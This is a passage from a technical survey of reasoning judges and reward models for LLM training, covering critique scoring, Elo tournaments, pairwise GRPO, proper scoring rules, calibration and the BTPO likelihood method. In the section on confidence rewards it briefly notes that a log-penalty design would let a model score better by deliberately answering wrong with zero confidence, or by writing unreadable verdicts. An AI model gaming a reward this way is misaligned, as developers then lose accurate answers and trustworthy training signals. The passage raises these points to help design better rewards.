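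The critiques raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion, relative to an ordinary scalar reward model trained on the same preferences. The gains in best-of-16 sampling on ArenaHard, a set of 500 demanding requests, were only 1.84 and 0.89 points. Llama 3.1 405B also labelled the training pairs and judged the ArenaHard responses, so part of the gain may come from learning that model's preferences through its critiques.

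These results don't show whether the layer's scores vary less once the critique has reached a conclusion. A score isn't capped at 1, so it can't saturate the way a probability does, but scores could still split into two clusters, one for favourable critiques and one for unfavourable. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a split in token probabilities after reasoning, and the layer's score is based on the same conclusion as those probabilities.

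The training gives the score layer some protection against collapse. The judge writes each critique without seeing the other response or the label, so a favourable critique will sometimes belong to the response that lost. If responses with one minor fault beat responses with two 70% of the time, the loss is lowest at a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the scores stay graded. GRAM-R², in contrast, learned from traces that name the winner, so its verdict token could copy the answer from the trace.

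Ankner and colleagues also averaged the score over several critiques, which raised accuracy on reasoning questions by at most 0.7 points. If the score jumped between two clusters from one critique to the next, averaging should have helped more. This is only weak evidence against clustering, because the critiques of a given response may all have reached the same verdict. A developer can check for clusters directly by sampling several critiques for each response and plotting the scores.

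*MM-RLHF* (2025) applies the design to models that take images as well as text. Its training critiques are human annotations that the researchers expanded, because the originals were too brief to help much. The scoring layer is trained on these expanded critiques but used with critiques the judge writes itself, the same mismatch that hurt Ankner and colleagues' judges.

A scalar reward model that writes no critique is still a serious alternative. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter scalar model had the best RewardBench score in its comparison, 95.1, against 92.1 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that reasons in two turns. But the reasoning judge had the higher average over three benchmarks, 84.2 to 78.8.

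### Ratings written as text

Using the judge's written score as the reward requires no added score layer. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) trained Llama judges to reason about one response and then write a score from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. The training data contains only pairs of responses, so the judge earns a reward when it gives the better response the higher score.

The judge therefore gets the same reward for scores of 8.0 and 7.9 as for scores of 9 and 2, so its training doesn't teach it how far apart two scores should be. This is harmless in best-of-n sampling, but in group-relative training the reward may look more finely graded than it is.

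The table compares this judge with the pairwise version of J1 on pairs from mathematics, science, code and instruction-following tests. A pairwise judge counts as correct only if it is right in both orders. The last column shows tied scores for pointwise judges and verdicts that changed with the order for pairwise judges.

| Judge | Correct | Tied or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise | 42.9% | 25.1% |
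| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| J1 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% |

The 70-billion-parameter judge tied more often than the smaller one. If a judge picked scores at random from k equally common values, two scores would match with probability 1/k, so a tie rate of 13.7% corresponds to about seven values. A judge given a fine scale in the prompt may use only some of its values, as GPT-5 did when it used about 20 of 101 ratings.

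Averaging written scores recovers much of the information lost to ties. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 written scores per response, the larger judge's accuracy on the full benchmark, which adds human preferences to the pairs above, rose from 57.8% to 70.0%. A single sampled score gave 57.9%, so the temperature didn't cause the gain. On the pairs in the table, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. If ties counted as errors, as the figures suggest, breaking the tied pairs correctly 72% of the time would account for the entire gain.

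This is a far larger benefit than DeepSeek-GRM got from 32 traces, but the judge started from a low score. The pairwise version of the same judge scored 69.6% on the full benchmark with one greedy trace per pair. The pointwise judge needed 64 traces per pair, or 32 per response, to do about as well. At 300 to 400 tokens per trace, that is roughly 11,000 tokens per response.

Written scores also cover somewhat less of the scale when the judge favors one response over another. Whitehouse and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter judge read two responses together and score both. Its scores clustered on a few values, with wide gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. The judge that read one response at a time used more of the scale, and the gaps between its scores were smaller.

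A yes-or-no rating is the coarsest scale. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reasons at length about a mathematical solution and then writes only whether it is correct. On their benchmark of hard problems, existing judges that reason were right 73.7–78.7% of the time, compared with 55.1–69.1% for those that don't.

### Rankings from 0/1 comparisons

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that reads two responses, reasons, and names the better one, with no ties allowed. Each verdict is a single bit, but comparing a response with several others and counting its wins gives a graded score.

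Suppose the judge compares four responses to the wine-stain question, W, X, Y and Z, in all six possible pairs. A 1 means the response in that row won.

| | against W | against X | against Y | against Z | Wins | Elo rating | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1048 | 1.34 |
| X | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1016 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 984 | −0.45 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 952 | −1.34 |

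The ratings come from the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players. It predicts that response A beats response B with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

which is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. After each result, the response's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. In the table all four start at 1000, K is 32, and the program applies all six results at once. Every E is then 0.5, so W gains 3 × 16 points. The advantages, with division by the standard deviation, match those of four evenly spaced probabilities such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

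Repeating the update over the same six results would keep raising W's rating, because an undefeated response has no finite best-fitting score. The number of passes is therefore a setting that affects the spacing of the rewards.

A judge that guesses can still produce a consistent ranking. Comparing four responses in pairs takes six comparisons, which have 64 possible outcomes. In 24 of these, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so guessing produces a perfect-looking ranking 37.5% of the time. When the responses are equally good, a yes-or-no judge would give them all the same reward, but a judge that can't declare ties nearly always creates winners and losers. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns that noise into full-sized updates.

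The full set of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of responses. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons. It pairs the responses at random, drops the loser of each pair and repeats until one is left.

| Responses | One rating each | Knockout, n − 1 | Every pair, n(n − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 120 |
| 32 | 32 | 31 | 496 |

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the numbers in the last two columns. A knockout suits best-of-n sampling but makes a poor reward, because a good response that meets the eventual winner in the first round ranks the same as the worst response. It can also eliminate the best response early. With 32 candidates, a response that wins each comparison 80% of the time wins all five rounds only 33% of the time.

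The knockout was almost as accurate as Elo ratings in *Reward Reasoning Model*. When the paper's 32-billion-parameter judge chose among eight solutions to competition mathematics problems, it reached 90.0% with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings. Taking a majority of eight verdicts per pair raised these to 90.4% and 90.5%.

The knockout tournament chose among 32 candidate answers to each question from three knowledge and mathematics tests. It picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time, and 79.7% with five votes per pair. A 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model picked a correct answer 55.8% of the time. The two models differ in training as well as method, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the tournament alone.

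Training a policy on the ratings is a more relevant test of their use as a reward. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on questions without reference answers. They sampled eight responses per group, compared each with four randomly chosen opponents, and used the resulting Elo ratings as rewards. Accuracy on two science and general knowledge tests rose steadily. The experiment doesn't compare these ratings with another reward, so it shows that the method works but not that it works better than one that requires less compute.

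Drawing opponents at random is meant to save comparisons, but drawing four per response does so only when there are more than nine responses. With eight responses, it takes 32 matches, while comparing every pair once takes 28.

### Training on comparisons without scoring each response

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward number. It trains the policy on fixed pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so a verdict without a score is enough. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, a policy trained this way on the 32-billion-parameter judge's verdicts scored 55.4 on ArenaHard, up from 18.3. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts instead gave 51.9, and the confidence intervals overlap.

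The choice of judge may matter less for DPO training than for selecting the best of several answers. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy on verdicts from each of five reasoning judges, and its average score on two instruction-following tests stayed between 10.5 and 12.1. When the judges picked the best of ten mathematics solutions, the paper's new judge chose correctly 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% and 35.2% for two others.

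DPO learns from pairs collected in advance and ignores how clearly a response won. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, adapt GRPO so that it can learn from comparisons of the policy's newest responses. They start from the identity

rᵢ − mean(r) = (1/G) × Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)

GRPO therefore needs only the differences between rewards, never the rewards themselves. Hong and colleagues replace each difference rᵢ − rⱼ with dᵢⱼ, the judge's verdict on how strongly response i beats response j, and set dⱼᵢ = −dᵢⱼ. Leaving out a small constant, the advantage becomes

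Aᵢ = Σⱼ dᵢⱼ / √[G/(2(G − 1)) × Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ²]

One version of the judge writes a strength from −3 to 3, excluding 0. The other only names a winner, and the program sets dᵢⱼ to plus or minus 1 divided by the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. A verdict reached in 500 tokens then counts three times as much as one that took 1,500, on the theory that close comparisons take longer to settle. This gives a graded signal without extra sampling, even when the judge's verdict probability has collapsed. But length is an indirect measure of doubt, since a judge may also need a long trace to check a calculation and end up certain.

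The formula has a useful property when verdicts contradict each other. The table gives the advantages for four responses, with each verdict counted as plus or minus 1. Both methods here use a standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, so the figures for win counts are slightly smaller than before.

| Wins of the four responses | Advantages from win counts | Advantages from the pairwise formula |
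|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.16, 0.39, −0.39, −1.16 | 1.06, 0.35, −0.35, −1.06 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87 | 0.35, 0.35, −0.35, −0.35 |

Wins of 2, 2, 1 and 1 are possible only if the judge's preferences form a cycle, such as W over X, X over Y and Y over W. Ordinary GRPO scales these small differences in wins back up. But in the pairwise formula, the denominator doesn't depend on the verdicts, so contradictions shrink the update.

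Hong and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2. The scalar reward model scored responses one at a time, and the other judges used the pairwise formula.

| Reward | Win rate, controlled for length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.5% | 31.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 27.5% | 33.1% |
| Judge with short reasoning, four samples per pair | 31.9% | 40.3% |
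| Think-RM, names a winner | 31.6% | 47.2% |
| Think-RM, writes a strength from −3 to 3 | 31.9% | 42.7% |

All the policies trained on comparisons did better than the one trained on scalar scores. But the scalar model had learned from only about 6,000 preference pairs and was already the less accurate judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pairwise formula and how much from the more accurate judge. Converting the same judge's verdicts into win counts would have separated the two. Long reasoning brought no gain after controlling for response length, and the policy with the 47.2% win rate wrote responses 23% longer than the one trained on scalar scores.

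The judge compares each pair in only one order, which leaves position bias in the updates. Four responses require six comparisons per prompt, each using 1,000 tokens or more, and eight responses would require 28. Hong and colleagues used a small model throughout because they considered a larger one too expensive.

### What the newest large models use

Comparisons appear to be the most common of these alternatives in large-scale training. Agnihotri and Kapoor summarise the technical reports of three Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 judges its own responses against a rubric (a list of criteria) by comparing them in pairs. For Kimi K3, an agentic judge writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament of binary comparisons. DeepSeek-V4 replaces scalar reward models with a generative reward model guided by a rubric, and the policy itself acts as that reward model.

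According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, none of the three reports says whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. A tournament can rank the responses in a group without calibrated scores, but the ranking doesn't show whether the best one was good.

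## Training the judge on a preference likelihood

Most reasoning judges are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the final verdict. This reward can make a judge more accurate, but it does not train the judge to report a probability of 0.7 when people would split 70–30. For a developer who can retrain the judge, the two main alternatives are to score the probability itself or to maximise the likelihood of people's choices, treating the reasoning trace as a hidden variable.

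### Rewards for the correct verdict

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, first fine-tune a judge on reasoning traces written by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, to justify a known label. They then train it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label and −1 when it doesn't. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses the same reward, while Whitehouse and colleagues give 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) treats this as the baseline method and points out that every token in the trace gets the same credit, whether or not it helped.

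If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scoring a wrong verdict −1 or 0 gives the same advantages, as with clamping. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, their judge scored up to 6.3 points lower on five of six benchmarks and 2.9 points higher on the sixth. If their training included the division, most of these differences are probably due to variation between runs.

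The labels often come from how the pairs were built rather than from human choices. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs in which one response was deliberately made worse. For everyday requests, a language model altered the request, and its answer to the altered version became the rejected response. The right verdict on such pairs is rarely in doubt, so a judge that learns to be certain about them is mostly justified. The same certainty is a problem on pairs where people would disagree.

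In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 setups on three tasks. Reasoning learned from rewards for correct answers made models worse at predicting how annotators would disagree. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting improved the predictions of models trained on human feedback, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

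### Rewards for the right probability

Suppose annotators prefer "A" with probability c, and the judge gives "A" probability p. As shown earlier, a 0/1 reward is highest when p is 0 or 1, unless c is 0.5.

A proper scoring rule is a reward whose average is highest when the reported probability is the true one. The Brier score, used as a penalty, is one example. Its average is

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

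The second term doesn't depend on the judge, so the penalty is lowest at p = c. The logarithmic score, −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, has the same property. For c = 0.7:

| Judge's probability for "A" | Average 0/1 reward | Average Brier penalty | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.250 | 0.76 |
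| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.294 | 1.39 |

For a judge that reasons first, it matters where the program applies the score. Let q be the probability of "A" after one trace, with an average of p over traces. If the program scores each q separately, the average Brier penalty becomes

(p − c)² + c(1 − c) + Var(q)

The extra term is the disagreement between traces that appears in the variance decomposition. The earlier judge that gave 0.99 after seven traces and 0.01 after three would have an average penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.21 for a judge that gave 0.7 after every trace. A Brier score on the verdict token therefore penalises probability collapse directly, even when the judge's average probability over traces is right.

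Gan and colleagues come closest to testing this. They show that the average update from their reward, which subtracts the stated probability, follows the gradient of the Brier score. Their reward gave lower calibration error than supervised training in all three pairs of runs. However, their judge writes no trace, so there was no disagreement between traces to remove.

Another option is to have the model write its confidence as a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that rewards an answer with 1 or 0 and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence s. If the answer is right with probability a, the average reward works out as

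a² − (s − a)²

The best confidence is s = a, and the reward at that point rises with a, so the model still gains from being right. The guide warns against using the log penalty in this formula. A model that is right half the time and reports a confidence of 0.5 would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while one that deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn about 0. A pairwise judge is less able to exploit this, because on a close pair neither verdict is certain to be wrong. But it could write an unreadable verdict, so unreadable verdicts need a separate penalty.

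*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that written confidence takes only a handful of values in practice, which would give a judge many tied rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed confidence rewards can lower accuracy, mainly on harder questions. Both papers studied models that answer questions, not judges.

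### Division by the standard deviation can undo the scoring rule

A proper scoring rule isn't enough to produce calibrated probabilities if GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a measured trait in cells. The model wrote its prediction as a percentage, and the reward was the log-likelihood of the experiment's result under that prediction.

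| Training method | Expected calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.036 | 68% |

A small example shows the cause. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the samples in a group predict 0.7 while the other half predict 0.9. When the event happens, the samples that predict 0.9 get 0.25 more reward than the others. When it doesn't, they get 1.10 less. They get less reward on average, since 0.7 × 0.25 is less than 0.3 × 1.10.

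After division, both gaps become the same size, because each group has only two different rewards. The overconfident samples now get the higher reward 70% of the time, so training favours them. The same happens with the Brier score. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, GRPO with division drove the predictions to the most extreme values allowed, as a 0/1 reward would.

Preference labels have the same structure, since most pairs have one label from a source that might have chosen differently. A developer who adds a calibration reward to a judge should therefore remove the division and check calibration separately from accuracy, because accuracy was almost the same with and without the division.

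### The trace as a hidden variable

Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), by Feng and colleagues, starts from annotators' records of which response won. These records include no reasoning trace, so a likelihood for the annotators' choices has to average over every trace the judge might write.

The judge reads one response at a time, and its score is the probability of "Yes" after a trace. Write q⁺ for that probability after one trace about the chosen response, and q⁻ for the rejected one. Their averages over traces are the marginal probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. BTPO models the preference as

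P(chosen beats rejected) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with log p as the score. The loss is the negative logarithm of this ratio:

L = −log [p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)]

Each p is an average over far more traces than a program could list. The usual workaround is Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that the average of log q is never larger than the log of the average of q. Training can then raise this lower bound instead of the true likelihood. Feng and colleagues state that this fails for preferences. The preference rises with log p⁺ but falls with log p⁻, so underestimating log p⁺ lowers the result while underestimating log p⁻ raises it.

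Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each have a marginal probability of 0.5, so the true preference is 0.5. The chosen response gets 0.9 after half its traces and 0.1 after the rest, while the rejected one always gets 0.5. Averaging logarithms replaces the chosen response's 0.5 with 0.3, which gives a preference of 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. If the rejected response's probability varies instead, the result is 0.625. The substitute can be too low or too high, so raising it doesn't guarantee a higher likelihood.

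Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient directly instead. Differentiating the loss gives

∇L = −w (∇log p⁺ − ∇log p⁻), where w = p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

The weight w is the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong preference. It is near 1 when the judge is confidently wrong, 0.5 when it is undecided and near 0 when it is confidently right.

To find ∇log p, start from ∇log p = ∇p / p. Since p averages q over traces that the judge itself samples, changing the judge's weights changes both the traces and the verdict after each one. This gives

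∇p = E[q × (∇log q + ∇log P(trace))]

With n sampled traces, the program estimates the top and bottom of ∇p / p from the same samples:

∇log p ≈ Σ ωᵢ (∇log qᵢ + ∇log P(traceᵢ)), where ωᵢ = qᵢ / Σ qⱼ

The weights ωᵢ add up to 1, and a trace that makes "Yes" more likely gets a larger weight. The first gradient trains the verdict and the second trains the reasoning. The formula divides one estimate by another, so it is biased for small n, but the bias disappears as n grows. Feng and colleagues use four traces per response.

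The paper says that 0/1 training lacks w and so weights all pairs equally. The methods differ more than this suggests. The table shows how strongly each one pushes the log-odds of the right verdict for a single labelled pair.

| Judge's probability for the right verdict | 0/1 reward | 0/1 reward, GRPO with division | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
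| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

A judge trained on 0/1 rewards learns little from the pairs it nearly always gets wrong, because it rarely samples the verdict that would earn a reward.

### One update with two traces per response

Suppose that in the wine stain example, annotators chose the advice to blot with cold water. The judge writes two traces for each response. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

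| Trace | Probability of "Yes" | Share ω | Weight in the update, w × ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water, first | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| Cold water, second | 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| Hot water, first | 0.8 | 0.67 | −0.40 |
| Hot water, second | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.20 |

The estimates are p⁺ = 0.4 and p⁻ = 0.6, so the judge gives the annotators' choice a probability of 0.4, and w is 0.6. The update raises the probability of both cold-water traces and of a "Yes" after each, and lowers the corresponding probabilities for hot water. It is strongest for the two traces that led to the most approval. If the judge had averaged 0.8 for cold water and 0.2 for hot, w would be 0.2 and the update would be a third as strong.

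Feng and colleagues' program differs from this formula only in how it trains the reasoning. It uses a version of GRPO that takes ω as the reward and divides by the standard deviation. With two traces, the advantages are always 1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap between the traces, so the second cold-water trace becomes less likely instead of slightly more likely.

### Accuracy on three preference datasets

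Feng and colleagues trained judges on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness (20,000 training pairs), instruction following (14,407) and mathematics (16,252). They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and did not fine-tune them on example traces. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Judge | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, Bradley-Terry loss | 67.9% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
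| GRAM, no reasoning | 68.7% | 50.2% | 81.0% |
| Pairwise reasoning, 0/1 reward | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Pointwise reasoning, 0/1 reward | 59.3% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| BTPO | 70.4% | 60.1% | 87.6% |

(Another table in the paper gives BTPO 61.4% and 85.4% in the last two columns. Those figures match the detailed results for other base models, so they may be a copying error.)

The comparison with the discriminative judge is more convincing. BTPO beat it in all 12 combinations of base model and dataset, by 1.3 to 4.8 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.4 to 2.7 on instruction following and 3.1 to 9.1 on mathematics. With 784 to 1,000 test pairs, a gap of 1 or 2 points on one model could be chance, but a lead in all 12 combinations is less likely to be.

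BTPO's much larger lead over 0/1 training is probably weaker evidence about the reward. Feng and colleagues raise any score below 50% to 50%, and they say such low scores typically come from formatting errors. Of the 24 results for 0/1 training, 8 are exactly 50.0%. BTPO's judge can't make these errors because it never has to write the verdict.

To check whether a lack of fine-tuning was the cause, Feng and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had been through both of its training stages. It scored 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0%, and further training on their data barely helped. But the 7-billion-parameter judge in *Reward Reasoning Model*, also trained on 0/1 rewards, picked the right solution in 88.0% of mathematics pairs on a different benchmark. A fairer control would keep BTPO's readout and change only the reward.

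An ablation on Llama 3.2 3B removed the weight w. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics, with a smaller drop on instruction following. Without w, the loss is log p⁻ − log p⁺, which has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it by pushing p⁻ towards 0 on pairs that the judge already ranks correctly. The ablation therefore shows that BTPO needs the weight, but not that the weight is why it outperforms 0/1 training.

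The reasoning also seems to need training. When Feng and colleagues gave traces from the untrained model to the discriminative judge, the judge's accuracy changed by less than a point on each dataset.

### Does BTPO prevent the collapse?

Feng and colleagues never report the spread of the "Yes" probability, before or after training. Their accuracy figures come from one greedy trace per response, so a pair counts as correct whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.9992 and 0.9991.

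The loss depends only on the averages p⁺ and p⁻, so it doesn't require a graded probability after each trace. A judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 after every trace has the same loss as one that gives it 1 after 70% of traces and 0 after the rest. BTPO can therefore keep the marginal probability graded even when the verdict token's probability collapses to 0 or 1 after each trace. A Brier score on the probability after each trace would distinguish the two judges.

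The traces that Feng and colleagues print suggest that the verdict probability is likely to collapse on mathematics. In one, the judge works out that √242 is 11√2 and writes that the proposed answer, 22, is incorrect before the program asks for the verdict. The traces about helpfulness are less decisive. In one, the judge calls a cappuccino recipe "somewhat helpful" and gives it 6 out of 10, which may leave more uncertainty at the verdict token.

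The ratio also has trouble separating two good responses. The table compares it with a preference computed from the difference in log-odds.

| "Yes" for chosen | "Yes" for rejected | Preference from the ratio | Preference from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.5003 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

To express a 90% preference, the judge has to give the rejected response a probability of 0.11 or less, even if that response is acceptable. "Yes" then means that a response would beat the alternatives in the training data, rather than that it is good.

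In principle this works against the kind of collapse where both responses get almost 1, because w is then about 0.5 and the loss keeps pushing them apart. But the push on the verdict token is very small. When nearly all the probability is on "Yes" and "No", the gradient of log q with respect to the gap between their logits is 1 − q. At q = 0.998, the push is 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.001, compared with 0.25 at q = 0.5. Most of the change would have to come through the traces, where dividing by the standard deviation gives readings of 0.999 and 0.998 the same advantages as 0.9 and 0.1. BTPO is therefore more likely to help a judge whose probabilities still vary than one that already outputs "Yes" for everything.

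A developer who uses a BTPO judge as a reward should average the probability of "Yes" over several traces and then take the logarithm, because this is the quantity that training fitted. The logarithm of the probability from a single trace is a different quantity, and after a collapse it can vary from nearly 0 to a large negative number between traces. The paper reports no experiments that train a policy on either quantity.

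### Training on graded labels

A judge can also learn degrees of preference from labels that record them. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter judge, trained mostly on data in Indian languages, that scores each of two responses and writes a rank from 1 to 6 comparing them. A rank above 3.5 favours one response, and a rank below 3.5 favours the other. The judge earns 4 points for favouring the right response and loses points for distance from the labels. If the labelled rank is 5 and both scores match their labels, writing 5 earns 4 points, writing 4 or 6 earns 3.4, and writing 3 loses 2.75, including 0.5 for contradicting the judge's own scores.

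*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which covers the same judge, explains that the distance terms matter because all eight sampled verdicts chose the same side in 78% of groups. A 0/1 reward would have taught the judge nothing from those groups. The developers also did not divide by the standard deviation, to avoid magnifying tiny differences in distance.

Another reward compares the distribution of the judge's ranks across a batch with that of the labels. Without it, the ranks collapsed onto a few values. The last column below is the share of ranks that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

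| Training step | Right side | Mismatch between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 0.229 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 0.305 |
| 60 | 81.3% | 0.108 |
| 100 | 82.0% | 0.083 |
| 140 | 83.1% | 0.173 |

Nearly all the accuracy gain came in the first 20 steps, while the mismatch got worse. A developer who stopped when accuracy levelled off would have kept the judge with the most distorted ranks. But matching the overall distribution is a weak test, because a judge could pass it by assigning the right mix of ranks to the wrong pairs. The judge also writes its ranks as text, so these figures don't show what happens to a token probability after reasoning.

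The developers trained a policy on this judge's scores. Twenty steps of training raised one measure of instruction following from 60.0 to 62.1, but the score for extracting answers from passages in Indian languages fell from 50.4 to 19.3. They didn't repeat the run with a judge trained on 0/1 labels, so the graded labels may not have contributed to either change.

Gemini Flash, a Google model, supplied most of the labels, so the gradations largely reflect another model's judgments. *DramaChain Bench* (2026) instead uses mean human scores to train judges of short video dramas, which give their score as an average over five rating tokens. But it down-weights or drops items on which people strongly disagreed, the ones that would best teach a judge to express uncertainty.

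*Z-Reward* (2026) trains a judge to give graded scores without reasoning first. A teacher model reasons about an image generated from a text prompt, then assigns a probability to each possible score. A student model learns to predict that distribution without seeing the teacher's reasoning trace. If the student trains with a cross-entropy loss on distributions from many sampled traces, its best prediction is their average, which is the teacher's marginal probability for each score. In principle, the student could then produce in one pass a graded score that would otherwise take dozens of traces, even if the teacher's probability collapses onto a single score after each trace.
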